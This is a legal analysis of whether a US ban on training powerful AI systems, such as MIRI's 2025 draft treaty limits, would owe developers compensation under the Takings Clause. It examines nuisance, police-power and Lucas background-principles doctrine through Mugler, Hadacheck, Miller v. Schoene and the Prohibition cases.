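# Nuisance and police-power exceptions to compensation when dangerous AI development is banned

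## How a ban on AI training becomes a claim for compensation

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution reads "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation." It lets the government take property but requires it to pay. For most of the nineteenth century, courts applied the clause mainly to land that officials had seized or flooded. In 1922, in *Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Mahon*, the Supreme Court accepted that a restriction on how owners use their property can also be a taking if it goes too far, even though they still own the property. Lawyers call this a regulatory taking.

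Most restrictions never become claims for compensation. American governments ban dangerous products and bar noxious trades from residential streets, usually without paying anyone. They do this under the police power, the general authority to protect public health, safety and morals. Strictly speaking, only the states have that power. Congress must rely on its listed powers, such as the power to regulate interstate commerce, though it often uses them for the same ends.

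A federal law forbidding the training of very powerful AI systems would test how much a government can forbid without paying compensation. Its supporters would defend it as protection against human extinction. The companies would answer that no such harm has occurred, that perhaps none will, and that they spent billions on equipment that was lawful when they bought it.

### A ban in concrete terms

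The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, published a detailed version of such a ban in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China, against building any AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. A treaty like this would need an American statute to bind private companies, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did in 1998, and any developer's lawsuit would be over that statute.

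The draft measures training in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs while it trains a model.

| Computing used | Rule under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, approved techniques only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
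| Further training of an already trained model, above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by then. They calculate that sixteen H100s (the Nvidia chip that serves as the draft's unit of computing capacity) would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, running at the same efficiency, would reach it in under three hours.

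The draft sets the limit this low on purpose. Its drafters would rather restrict models by what the models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so the draft uses computing power as a proxy for danger. The ban therefore catches many training runs that would have hurt no one. The draft even includes a presumption that unauthorised training over the limits is aimed at superintelligence. In court, a developer would want to talk about its own training run, while the government would want to talk about the whole class of such runs.

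Companies could keep running their existing models, and research on particular applications such as drug discovery would remain lawful. The treaty's technical body could also allow exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. Any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Large data centres could stay in place and remain privately owned, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

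A less detailed proposal is before Congress. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of their bill, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and the supervised destruction of any superintelligence. The summary does not mention compensation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress when its sponsors unveiled it in September.

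### What a developer would lose

Take a company with a large data centre and a training run half finished on the day the MIRI rules take effect.

Under a ban on large-scale AI training, a company keeps its building and chips but loses the right to use them for that training. At the 2025 price, 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. The chips could keep most of that value after the ban, depending on how much customers will pay to run existing models on them.

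The unfinished training run stops and could resume only with the permission of the treaty's technical body. The developer is left with half-trained model weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves, and these may be worth very little. It cannot recover the electricity and engineers' time already used.

A company with finished weights may still run them and charge for access, but the 10^23 limit on further training prevents it from improving them much. Its competitors cannot release anything much better either, so a ban might prop up the value of the leading existing models for years, and the government's lawyers would surely make that argument.

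The company could also claim the profit it expected from its next model. This claim is probably the largest and the weakest. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), which concerned a ban on selling eagle feathers, the Supreme Court considered lost future profits a very weak basis for a takings claim when the owner keeps the physical property.

### From loss to claim

A company that suffers a loss from the ban has a claim for compensation only if it owned property in the constitutional sense, the government took that property, and no exception excuses the government from paying. If all three conditions are met, the remaining question is how much the government owes.

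Chips and buildings are clearly property. Model weights are a less certain case, though they may qualify as trade secrets, and a model that does not exist yet is even more doubtful. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think courts are unlikely to find that a developer has a protected interest in a model before it exists, although money already spent on the project could create an expectation of one. They were writing about the right to a fair procedure, but a takings claim over an unfinished training run would face the same difficulty.

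Whether the government has *taken* the property depends on which of three kinds of claim the company can make out.

In a **physical taking**, the government seizes property, occupies it, or gives it to someone else. Hodges and La Fetra (2025), in *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado*, quote the distinction drawn in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) between physically taking property and restricting the owner's ability to use it. The owner nearly always gets paid for a physical taking, however small, as with the cable box on a roof in *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982). The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* applies *Loretto* to a separate Sanders plan, under which the government would acquire half the stock of the major AI companies. A ban on training would leave the chips with their owner, so the physical rule would matter mostly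 if enforcement went further, for instance if officials removed chips or erased weights. Scher and colleagues mention the Takings Clause only when they discuss moving chips into central facilities, where they suggest that the government could seize the chips and pay for them. They do not ask whether it would owe anything for the forbidden training.

**Total loss.** Under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a regulation that removes every economically beneficial use of land is a taking, unless existing property or nuisance law already barred the use. A data centre that can still run old models has not lost every use. To claim a total loss, the company would have to define its property narrowly, for example as the half-trained model alone, and persuade a court that a rule made for land also covers a model.

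**The Penn Central test.** Courts decide all other claims with a balancing test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York* (1978), in which the owner of Grand Central Terminal received no compensation after the city refused to let it build an office tower on top. They weigh the economic impact on the owner, how far the rule upsets reasonable expectations behind the investment, and the character of the government's action. Owners usually lose. AI developers have an unusual problem with expectations because their own chief executives have warned of the danger. Scher and colleagues quote Sam Altman of OpenAI calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015, and cite an estimate by Dario Amodei of Anthropic of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. A company whose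 head says such things will find it awkward to argue that it did not foresee a ban. It could reply, with some justice, that the government heard the same warnings and let it keep building.

If the company wins, compensation is usually the fair market value of the lost property, measured at the time of the taking. The company's past spending on that property is only evidence of its value.

### Where the claim goes

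Under the Tucker Act of 1887, takings claims against the United States for more than $10,000 go to the Court of Federal Claims in Washington. The court sits without a jury, so a single judge would hear expert testimony on extinction risk and on the price of partly trained weights. Appeals go to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, and the Supreme Court may then choose to take the case.

The ban would stay in force while a company sought compensation. The Supreme Court explained in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) that as long as an owner has an adequate way to obtain compensation, courts have no basis for blocking the government's action as an unpaid taking. A company that wants the ban struck down needs a different argument, such as that the ban violates free speech or exceeds Congress's authority, and must bring it in federal district court. If the company also seeks compensation,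 the order of filing matters, because the Court of Federal Claims cannot hear a suit while the same plaintiff has one pending elsewhere over substantially the same facts.

*AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) describes *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, in which a federal appeals court struck down an entire Massachusetts statute on tobacco ingredients because it gave the companies no means of claiming compensation. That argument should fail against a federal ban, since the Tucker Act provides the means by default. Congress could also require claims to go to arbitration first, an arrangement the Supreme Court accepted for pesticide makers in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984).

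Whether the ban is valid and whether the government must pay compensation for it are separate questions, and the evidence that settles one may not settle the other. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent, and they consider this ample reason to stop. It is probably enough to make the ban valid, because courts uphold ordinary economic regulation if they can conceive of a rational basis for it, as Mark and Scher explain. The government would need more than a rational basis to avoid paying compensation.

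### Three ways of not paying

The government has three arguments available, and people often run them together under the name of a "police-power exception".

The harmful-use argument is that stopping an owner from injuring the public takes nothing from the owner. The oldest cases support this argument, and in them the courts mostly deferred to the legislature on what was harmful.

An argument from background principles is about whether the company ever owned the right it claims to have lost. If property and nuisance law already forbade the activity before Congress acted, the company never had a right to carry it on, so the ban took nothing from it. For this argument, the government has to show that the older law did forbid the activity, and the legislature's opinion is not enough.

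Necessity excuses the government from paying for a real loss. The company had a right to its property, but the government destroyed it to avert an imminent public disaster. The classic example is a house pulled down in the path of a fire. A ban like MIRI's fits this exception poorly because Scher and colleagues insist that the halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous system, possibly years before, which makes it hard to call the disaster imminent.

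### What lawyers have written so far

No court appears to have ruled on whether a ban on AI training is a taking, and no published article appears to focus on that question, although an unreported decision or a pending complaint could easily have escaped notice.

Mark and Scher (Scher is also the first-named author of the MIRI draft) examine two policies, government approval of AI models and the classification of AI research as secret, under the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment. Near the end they note that restricting a model's release may require compensation for the money sunk into it, but they say a takings analysis is "beyond the scope of this paper". They also point out that officials may act without a prior hearing in an emergency, as when they seize diseased food, and they expect courts to extend this to dangerous AI. That may be right, but the timing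 of a hearing doesn't determine whether the company is compensated. The abstract of the later, retitled version, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, calls on the government to define when developers acquire a legal interest in their models, a question that would also matter in a takings case.

Musser, a law student at New York University, writes about a different kind of rule, laws that force AI companies to disclose trade secrets. His main example is xAI, Elon Musk's company, which sued California in December 2025 over a statute requiring public summaries of training data. According to LawAI, a legal research group, xAI claimed both an automatic taking and a regulatory one. In March 2026 a federal court refused to suspend the statute because xAI had not shown that such high-level summaries threatened any secret, and xAI appealed. The analogy with a training ban is weak, because publishing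 a secret destroys it, while a company forbidden to train keeps its secrets but has less use for them. Musser advises regulators to consider substantive performance standards instead of disclosure, partly to avoid the Takings Clause, but he means numerical fairness rules, not a ban. He discusses the exceptions for emergencies and public health in a few sentences at the end, and leaves it to future litigation whether courts would extend them to AI.

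Campaigners for a ban have not addressed compensation. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by Leahy and Alfour, rejects a moratorium on new American data centres and calls for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, but it does not discuss what either policy would cost the government in compensation.

The closest scholarship on banning a software business concerns TikTok. In 2024 Congress ordered the app's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell it or have it banned in the United States. *TakeTok*, a comment in the University of Chicago Legal Forum, applies the Penn Central test for regulatory takings to such a ban and concludes that the government owes no compensation. An AI developer could argue that its case is different, because ByteDance could have sold TikTok to a buyer who could legally keep running it, while nobody would buy the right to finish a training run that is illegal for everyone.

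## Mugler, Hadacheck and Miller: bans upheld without payment

Lawyers who argue that banning a harmful use is not a taking rely mainly on three Supreme Court decisions, about a brewery, a brickyard and some cedar trees. In each case the owner had acted lawfully before the ban, lost a good deal of money because of it and got no compensation. The Court gave a different reason each time, and some of those reasons apply to AI training better than others.

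All three owners relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars states from depriving anyone of property "without due process of law". The Takings Clause originally bound only the federal government, and the Supreme Court began holding the states to the same duty of payment in 1897. Strictly speaking, the Court was deciding whether each ban was a proper use of state power, and it treated compensation as part of that question. Later courts have nonetheless cited the decisions as takings cases.

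### The Kansas breweries

Peter Mugler built a brewery in Salina, Kansas, in 1877 for $10,000. Three years later the state's voters amended their constitution to forbid making or selling alcohol except for medical, scientific and mechanical purposes, and the ban took effect on 1 May 1881. Mugler kept brewing without a permit, and a court fined him $100. Both sides agreed that the brewery was worth $10,000 for making beer and at most $2,500 for anything else, so he stood to lose at least three-quarters of its value.

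In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the fine and let the state close a second brewery, in Atchison, whose owners said the buildings were useless for any other business. Justice John Marshall Harlan reasoned that everyone in the United States holds property under an implied obligation not to injure the community with it, and that the legislature may decide which uses are injurious. When it forbids one of them, the owner still has the property and can sell it or put it to any lawful use, so in Harlan's view the state has taken nothing. He distinguished an earlier case in which the Court had treated a dam's flooding of a man's land as a taking, because that owner had done no harm with his land, whereas Kansas was only ending a nuisance.

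The brewers argued that beer had been legal when they built their breweries. Justice Harlan answered that Kansas had never promised to keep its laws unchanged.

If *Mugler* were the only precedent, an AI developer would almost certainly lose a claim for compensation. Congress would declare large training runs dangerous, and the company would keep its chips and could use them for anything else. The billions it had spent under the old law would not matter. The opinion could also cover future harms, because Harlan wrote of businesses that "are, or may become, hurtful to society".

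The developer's best reply would be that the evidence of danger is weaker. Harlan thought everyone knew the dangers of drink, and he cited statistics linking it to poverty and crime, but there are no such statistics for human extinction. However, he required only that the legislature have "reasonable grounds", and the public warnings from AI companies' own chief executives would probably meet that standard.

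Justice Stephen Field agreed that Mugler should lose but dissented over the Atchison brewery. He objected in part that the statute ordered officers to destroy the bottles, glasses and other equipment they found, even if the owner could have used them in a lawful business. An AI ban would avoid this objection if it left chips in place, but not if it ordered officials to destroy them.

### The Los Angeles brickyard

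J. C. Hadacheck bought eight acres with a valuable bed of clay outside Los Angeles, far from any house, and made bricks there for seven years, according to LexPlug's *Hadacheck v. Sebastian*, a summary for law students. The city then grew, annexed his land and banned brickmaking in the district. Quimbee's *Hadacheck v. Sebastian*, another student summary, puts the land's value at up to $800,000 for commercial use and under $60,000 for housing. On those figures, the ban cost him about $740,000, or more than 92 per cent of the land's value.

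The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Hadacheck in 1915. Justice Joseph McKenna accepted that brickmaking was a lawful trade and that Hadacheck had been there first. Neither fact protected him, because neighbours now complained that the smoke and dust made them ill, and a rule that favoured whoever came first would keep a city in its early state. McKenna wrote that private interests standing in the way of progress "must yield to the good of the community". In a short blog post, *There must be progress*, Blackman (2012) was amused that this line came from a justice who had joined the majority in *Lochner v. New York*, the 1905 decision that struck down a limit on bakers' working hours.

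*Hadacheck* helps the government mainly against a developer who argues that its business was lawful and harmless when it started. A business can become intolerable without its owner doing anything new. Something similar could happen with AI, since better algorithms allow the same amount of computing to produce a more capable model each year. A training run of 10^24 FLOP that worried nobody in 2023 might be dangerous a few years later because of other people's discoveries.

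The comparison is weaker in two other respects. Residents near the brickyard said they were already getting sick, while the harm from superintelligence is a prediction. The city also banned brickmaking in only one district, so Hadacheck could still dig up his clay and fire it elsewhere, although he said hauling it away would be unprofitable. An AI developer would have nowhere to move the work under a national ban backed by a treaty.

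### The Virginia cedars

Cedar-apple rust is a fungus that has to alternate between red cedars and apple trees. It forms galls on the cedars, which it hardly harms, and the galls release spores that blow onto apple trees and ruin the fruit and leaves. The rust cannot pass from one apple tree to another, so removing the cedars near an orchard breaks the cycle. Fischel (2004), in *The Law and Economics of Cedar-Apple Rust*, cites a report to Virginia's fruit growers according to which the rust caused 53 per cent of the state's apple losses to disease in a single year.

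A Virginia law of 1914 therefore declared cedars close to apple orchards a public nuisance. Once a county or district adopted the law, the state entomologist could order owners to cut the trees down. The distance was eventually set at two miles. Dr Casper Otto Miller, his mother and his sister had about 200 sizeable cedars along the drive to their house near New Market. They estimated the loss in their property's value at $5,000 to $7,000, when the average family earned $2,340 a year by Fischel's figures. They could keep the wood, and a court allowed them $100 for removing the trees, but they received nothing for the lost value. Miller had voted for the law during his one term in the state legislature, where it passed 88 to 0.

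In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the state. Justice Harlan Fiske Stone declined to decide whether the cedars were a nuisance at common law or whether a statute could make them one, whereas Justice Harlan had relied on calling the breweries a nuisance in *Mugler*. Stone reasoned that Virginia had to lose either cedars or apples, and that letting the rust spread would have been "none the less a choice". A state in that position may destroy one kind of property to save another that its legislature considers more valuable to the public. According to the decision's official summary, preferring the public interest in this way, even to the point of destroying private property, is a distinguishing mark of the police power.

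The ruling in Miller did not require anyone to be at fault. Fischel points out that the apple trees were as necessary to the rust as the cedars were, and that the cedar owners gained nothing from the cutting. By contrast, a peach grower whose infected trees the state destroys can at least expect the same programme to protect his orchard later.

This reasoning would help a government that could not prove that AI training is a nuisance, because it would only have to choose between the developers' property and everyone else's safety. The government could also cite Stone's remark about inaction against a company that wants it to wait and see. However, Stone allowed the choice because it was "unavoidable". Scientists had worked out the fungus's life cycle by 1888, and anyone could inspect the damage to orchards. Growers could buy fungicide sprays, but the sprays washed off, cost too much and could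 injure the trees. An AI developer would say that its safety testing and security controls work where the sprays did not, so the government does not have to choose. The court would then have to decide how well those measures work, which is most of what the two sides disagree about.

The relative property values in Miller also make it an awkward precedent for an AI ban. Red cedars had almost no commercial value, while Virginians had invested many millions of dollars in orchards. Fischel argues that people at the time, including most cedar owners, assumed that the more valuable crop should be protected. If a court counted only market value, the AI companies would be in the apple growers' position. The government would have to count the human lives at risk, multiplied by a disputed probability that they would be lost. Even a small probability gives an enormous expected loss, but Stone was comparing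 two kinds of tree that already existed, one of which was visibly damaging the other.

*Miller* also bears on whether a developer could escape the ban by proving that its own run was harmless. Fischel found a note by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes on a draft of Stone's opinion, which led him back to *Miller v. Horton* (1891). In that case Holmes, then a Massachusetts judge, held that officials owed compensation for killing a horse they wrongly believed to be diseased. Fischel argues that Holmes treated the cedars differently because the horse's owner never had a chance to contest the diagnosis. The cedar owners could go to court to dispute whether their trees stood within two miles of an orchard, though showing that the trees were free of rust would not have helped them. By the same logic, a developer could dispute how much computing its run would use but could not win by showing that the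 run was safe.

The history of the Virginia statute makes *Miller* a weaker precedent for refusing all payment. The 1914 law set up a fund to compensate cedar owners, financed by a special tax on apple trees. Growers came to fear that landowners would drain the fund with claims for trees that were worth more as timber than standing, and the state's highest court read the damages section narrowly. Fischel thinks Virginia was right not to pay for lost property value, partly because courts in West Virginia, where owners could claim under a nearly identical law, awarded so little that calculating the awards would have cost far more than paying them.

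That defence would fail for a data centre, since a loss of billions would justify paying for expert witnesses. His worry about opportunistic claims is more relevant. If Congress promised to compensate companies for every banned training run, they would have less reason to hold off buying chips while the ban was under debate.

### National Prohibition

Federal bans on alcohol are a closer parallel to a national ban on AI training, because the owners invoked the Fifth Amendment directly. Congress passed the War-Time Prohibition Act in November 1918, just after the armistice with Germany. The Act banned the sale of distilled spirits for drinking from 30 June 1919, except for export. A Kentucky company with whisky in its warehouses argued that the ban took its property.

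The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a whisky owner's takings claim in *Hamilton v. Kentucky Distilleries & Warehouse Co* (1919). Justice Louis Brandeis pointed out that the government had not appropriated any whisky and that owners had had more than seven months to sell it freely. He considered the restriction "far less severe" than those the Court had upheld in *Mugler*. He did not decide whether a government could suddenly forbid all sale of liquor that people already owned.

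The Supreme Court refused to call the seven-month period unreasonable, even though some of the whisky was too young to sell well in that time. Immature whisky is a fair comparison for a half-trained model, because in both cases the owner has already spent the money and the ban comes before the product is ready. The distillers were somewhat better off, because they could still export the whisky or sell it for purposes other than drinking.

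Brandeis also dealt with the objection that Congress has no general police power. The Supreme Court held that when Congress bans liquor under its war power, the Fifth Amendment limits it no more than the Fourteenth would limit a state imposing the same ban. Supporters of an AI ban would argue that the same applies to the power over interstate commerce. It probably does, although Brandeis was writing about a temporary wartime measure and MIRI's draft has no fixed end date.

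Three weeks later, *Jacob Ruppert v. Caffey* (1920) showed that the grace period mattered less than *Hamilton* had suggested. The National Prohibition Act of October 1919 immediately extended the wartime ban to all beer with at least half a per cent of alcohol. Jacob Ruppert's New York brewing company, which had a large stock of weak beer, argued that the beer was not intoxicating and that Congress therefore had no power to ban it. The company lost in the U.S. Supreme Court by five votes to four. Brandeis acknowledged the hardship of an immediate ban but left the timing to Congress, and he found no taking even of the beer already in the vats. So allowing companies a few months to finish their training runs would make an AI ban easier to defend, but these cases do not require it.

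*Ruppert* may be the more useful case on rules that also cover harmless conduct. Congress had set a simple numerical limit that covered harmless beer, because officials could not easily enforce a ban that depended on whether each beer was intoxicating. Harlan had accepted a similar argument in 1887, when he let Kansas forbid brewing for one's own use because the whole scheme might otherwise fail. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is the same kind of rule, since it also covers harmless runs.

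After January 1920 Prohibition rested on a constitutional amendment, which weakened the owners' position further. In *Clarke v. Haberle Crystal Springs Brewing Co.* (1930), a brewery sought a tax deduction for its lost goodwill, and Holmes thought it obvious that the owners of a business abolished as noxious under the Constitution could not demand compensation. An AI ban would be an ordinary statute, but *Mugler* continued to apply to ordinary statutes too. Decades later a federal court relied on it in a dispute over a halted plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel.

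### When a restriction goes too far

Holmes also wrote the main decision on the owners' side. In 1878 the Pennsylvania Coal Company had sold the surface of some land but kept the coal underneath, and the buyer accepted the risk that the ground might sink. A 1921 state law forbade mining that would make houses collapse. The Mahons, whose house stood on the land, sued to stop the company from digging beneath it.

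The Supreme Court sided with the company in *Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Mahon* (1922), with only Brandeis dissenting. Holmes accepted that government could hardly function if it had to pay for every loss of value a new law caused. But a regulation that "goes too far" is a taking, and he thought this one did, because making the coal unprofitable to mine was almost the same as destroying it. He did not see damage to a single private house as a public nuisance. He also did not think safety justified the law, because the company could warn people before it dug. Brandeis considered the law an ordinary ban on a dangerous use and would have upheld it without payment.

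Fischel remarks that Pennsylvania could have defended its law in *Mahon* on the anti-nuisance grounds that later succeeded in *Miller*. Holmes joined the unanimous Court in *Miller* only six years after *Mahon*, so he evidently did not think he had abolished the older rule. Lawyers have tried for a century to reconcile the two decisions, which is hard to do.

The most useful part of *Mahon* for an AI developer is that the size of the loss counts, even when a government says it is protecting people. Holmes's reasons for discounting the danger would not help the developer much. He noted that the damage was to a single house and that a warning could protect the people in it, but dangerous AI could threaten everyone on Earth, and a warning would not help people who have nowhere to go. The developer also has no equivalent of the 1878 deed, because the public never agreed to bear the risk of its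 training runs.

The Court ruled on Pennsylvania coal mining again in *Keystone Bituminous Coal Association v. DeBenedictis* (1987). A newer law required mining companies to leave about half the coal in place under homes, public buildings and cemeteries. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for five justices, upheld it and repeated Harlan's principle that owners hold property on condition that they do not injure the community. He added that the Takings Clause does not require a state to pay whenever it enforces this principle.

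Stevens also relied on how little the companies had lost. They had to leave 27 million tons of coal in the ground, less than 2 per cent of what they had in the affected mines, and they had not shown that they could no longer mine at a profit. It is unclear whether he would have had five votes if the law had closed the mines. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters, wanted to confine the nuisance exception to real nuisances and denied that it had ever allowed a state to destroy the whole value of a property without paying. A developer that can still earn money by running existing models looks more like the coal companies in *Keystone* than like an owner whose property has lost all its value.

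### Could a legislature call anything harmful?

In the Circuit Court, D. Kansas' *State v. Walruff and Others*, decided a year before *Mugler*, federal judge David Brewer held that Kansas could not use its liquor ban to close the defendants' brewery in Lawrence without compensation. The brewery was worth $50,000 for making beer and no more than $5,000 for anything else. Brewer objected that if calling a use harmful is enough to avoid payment, legislatures will be tempted to call many things harmful. In his opinion, part of which appears in Oxford University Press' *State of Kansas v Walruff*, he described a large factory in his own city that made glucose, a cheap sugar that some people thought unhealthy. He asked whether the next legislature, if it agreed with them, could shut the factory and leave the owners with the loss.

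A Kansas judge named Martin, whose opinion the Supreme Court reprinted in its report of *Mugler*, replied to Brewer with an example. If a new state neglected to ban gambling houses and brothels, and investors put a great deal of money into them, the state would have to buy them all out under Brewer's view, including their furniture and goodwill, before it could close them.

Both examples have some force. Martin shows that lawful investment does not by itself create a right to payment. Brewer shows that a legislature's opinion is not enough by itself to remove that right. They differ over who should decide whether a use is harmful. Harlan left most of that decision to the legislature, but promised that courts would step in if it used protecting the public as a pretext for depriving owners of their property.

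Courts soon showed that that promise gave owners little protection. Pennsylvania had banned margarine in 1885, a measure that stood to benefit dairy farmers. A seller named Powell offered to prove that his product was wholesome and that the ban would destroy a substantial investment. His case closely resembled Brewer's example of the glucose factory. In *Powell v. Pennsylvania* (1888), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the legislature could decide whether to suppress the whole trade, including harmless products, and that the state owed no compensation.

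The objection is therefore a sound criticism of *Mugler*. It also helps explain why the Court in *Lucas* reinterpreted all these cases and stopped deferring to the legislature when a landowner had suffered a total loss. Fischel thinks the cedar law would have passed even that stricter test, because farmers had long accepted that the less valuable host of such a fungus should be destroyed.

The charge of pretext is weaker against an AI ban than it was against the margarine law. The ban would apply equally to every developer, and the government would not acquire the chips or the models, so a judge would have little reason to suspect a hidden purpose.

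But Congress could be sincere and still be mistaken about the danger. In the three leading cases the harm already existed (drunkenness, sick neighbours or rusted apples), and the owners disputed who should bear the cost of stopping it. The margarine case comes closest to a ban based on a harm that nobody had demonstrated, and a government lawyer would be wise not to rely on it. Modern courts have sometimes required more than a suspected danger. Florida's courts made the state pay for healthy citrus trees that it had burned as a precaution against disease.

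## Lucas and the limit set by existing property and nuisance law

For a century after *Mugler*, a state that banned a harmful use could usually avoid paying compensation by pointing to its legislature's finding of harm. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), five justices removed that defence for regulations that leave land with no economic use. The government then owes compensation unless property or nuisance law already forbade the use. If courts extended this rule to AI, the government would have to show that large training runs were unlawful before Congress banned them, however good its reasons for the ban.

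### Two lots on the Isle of Palms

David Lucas was a contractor and part owner of a housing development on the Isle of Palms, a barrier island near Charleston. In 1986 he paid $975,000 for two of the development's last four vacant lots, about 300 feet from the beach. He wanted to build family houses like the ones next door, and no state or local rule prevented him from doing so.

Prices there had risen quickly. One of the lots sold for $96,660 in 1979 and cost Lucas $475,000 seven years later. The land was also unstable. Justice Harry Blackmun pointed out in his dissent that the sea had covered both lots from 1957 to 1963, and that in about half of the previous forty years at least part of the property had been beach or had flooded twice a day.

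In 1988 South Carolina passed the Beachfront Management Act. Officials drew a line based on how far the shore had eroded over forty years, and the Act banned habitable buildings on the seaward side, with no exceptions. Both of Lucas's lots lay on that side, where he could still build a narrow walkway or a small deck.

Lucas did not dispute that the Act was valid or that building so close to the dunes was harmful, but he argued that the state owed him compensation because his land had become worthless. The trial judge agreed and ordered the state to pay $1,232,387.50. South Carolina's highest court reversed. It accepted the legislature's unchallenged findings and applied the *Mugler* line of cases, under which a state owes no compensation for preventing serious public harm, however much the owner loses.

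### The total-loss rule

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, treated a total loss as a taking in itself, so courts should not weigh the public interest against the owner's loss.

Scalia admitted that the Court had never explained this rule and suggested some reasons for it. To the owner, losing every use of land is much the same as losing the land. Total losses are also rare enough that paying for them would not cripple the government, which Holmes had worried about in *Mahon*. Scalia also suspected that a state that orders an owner to leave land in its natural condition may be getting a nature reserve without paying for it.

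Scalia reconciled the rule with the brewery and brickyard cases by observing that none of those owners had claimed a total loss. This reading is strained because, as Blackmun pointed out, the Atchison brewers had come very close to claiming one. Still, it means *Lucas* left the older cases in force for partial losses, including the loss of a developer that can still use its chips.

### Harm and benefit

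Scalia rejected the legislature's finding because the same law can be described as preventing a harm or conferring a benefit. South Carolina could say it was stopping Lucas from damaging the coast, or that it was creating an ecological reserve on his land. State courts had already divided in this way over wetlands. New Hampshire's court required no compensation when the government stopped an owner from filling a marsh, because filling it would harm nearby fisheries. Connecticut's court praised the goal of a similar ban but still required the government to pay.

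The South Carolina legislature's findings cited both the prevention of harm from storms and the benefits of preserving wildlife habitat and beaches, which brought in about two-thirds of the state's tourism revenue. Scalia wrote that the test would be "whether the legislature has a stupid staff" if reciting a harm were enough to avoid paying compensation.

An AI ban invites the same argument. Its supporters would say that it stops developers from endangering everyone. A developer could say that it gives the public extra safety at the expense of a few companies, which must give up a lawful and profitable business.

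It is more natural to describe a ban on dangerous AI development as preventing harm than it was for the beachfront building ban in Lucas. Whether something counts as a harm or as a missing benefit depends on what people were already entitled to. Reasonable people can disagree about whether the public was entitled to empty dunes in front of Lucas's lots, but nobody disputes that people are entitled not to be killed by AI.

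The developer's description is more plausible for training runs that are probably safe, many of which MIRI's limit covers. Forbidding a harmless run to be sure of stopping a dangerous one is a bit like buying insurance, and the developer can fairly ask why it alone should pay. Extinction is still a harm, but Congress could not settle the question under *Lucas* by adding findings about extinction to the statute.

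### Epstein and Sax

Two law professors, Joseph Sax and Richard Epstein, had already given opposite explanations of why governments may prevent some harms without paying.

Sax, whose 1964 article *Takings and the Police Power* Scalia quoted, thought it was a mistake to look for a wrongdoer, because the brickmaker and his neighbours were both using their land in respectable but incompatible ways. He made compensation depend on what the government was doing. It should pay when it acquires something for its own operations, such as land for an airport, but it need not compensate the loser, however large the loss, when it settles a conflict between private parties. In 1971 he revised the theory to concentrate on uses whose effects spill over onto other people, which gave governments even more room to regulate without compensation.

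Epstein kept the idea of wrongdoing that Sax had discarded. In *Takings* (1985), he argued that a government has no more right to interfere with property than the citizens it represents. If a factory's neighbours could go to court to stop its fumes, the state can also stop the fumes and owes the factory nothing. But if no citizen had a right to stop the use, the state must compensate the owner, sometimes with a benefit instead of money, as when a zoning rule restricts the neighbours equally.

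Scalia used Sax's criticism of the harm test but reached a rule much closer to Epstein's. He distrusted the legislature's judgment about harm, so he asked what a court could already have forbidden. Epstein would ask the same question about partial losses, but Scalia limited the rule to total losses.

Under Sax's 1964 theory, the government would probably owe no compensation for an AI ban, because it would be settling a conflict between developers and the people they put at risk, without acquiring any chips or models. It would look more like it was acquiring property if Congress banned private training and then moved the companies' hardware into a government project. Under Epstein's theory, the government could stop a training run that threatened to kill people without paying the developer, since the potential victims had a right not to be killed. A developer whose run posed no real threat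 would seem to have a good claim to compensation.

Each theory has problems when applied to AI. Sax's would let a government ruin almost any business without compensation once it had found a conflict to settle, which was Judge Brewer's objection in the glucose example. Epstein's depends on the lawsuits neighbours could bring, which courts developed for smoke, noise and floods. A small chance of killing everyone fits poorly into a dispute between neighbours, but it would be odd if the public had weaker protection because the danger was so widespread.

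### What the government would have to prove

Scalia's exception covers only limits that "inhere in the title itself", in what he called the background principles of a state's property and nuisance law. A new regulation must do no more than a court could already have done, such as granting a neighbour an order against a private nuisance or the state an order against a public one. Scalia also kept the old rule about destroying buildings to stop a fire.

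To satisfy this test, the government has to identify law that forbids the particular use, and its reading of the precedents must be objectively reasonable. Citing the general maxim that people should not use their property to injure others is not enough.

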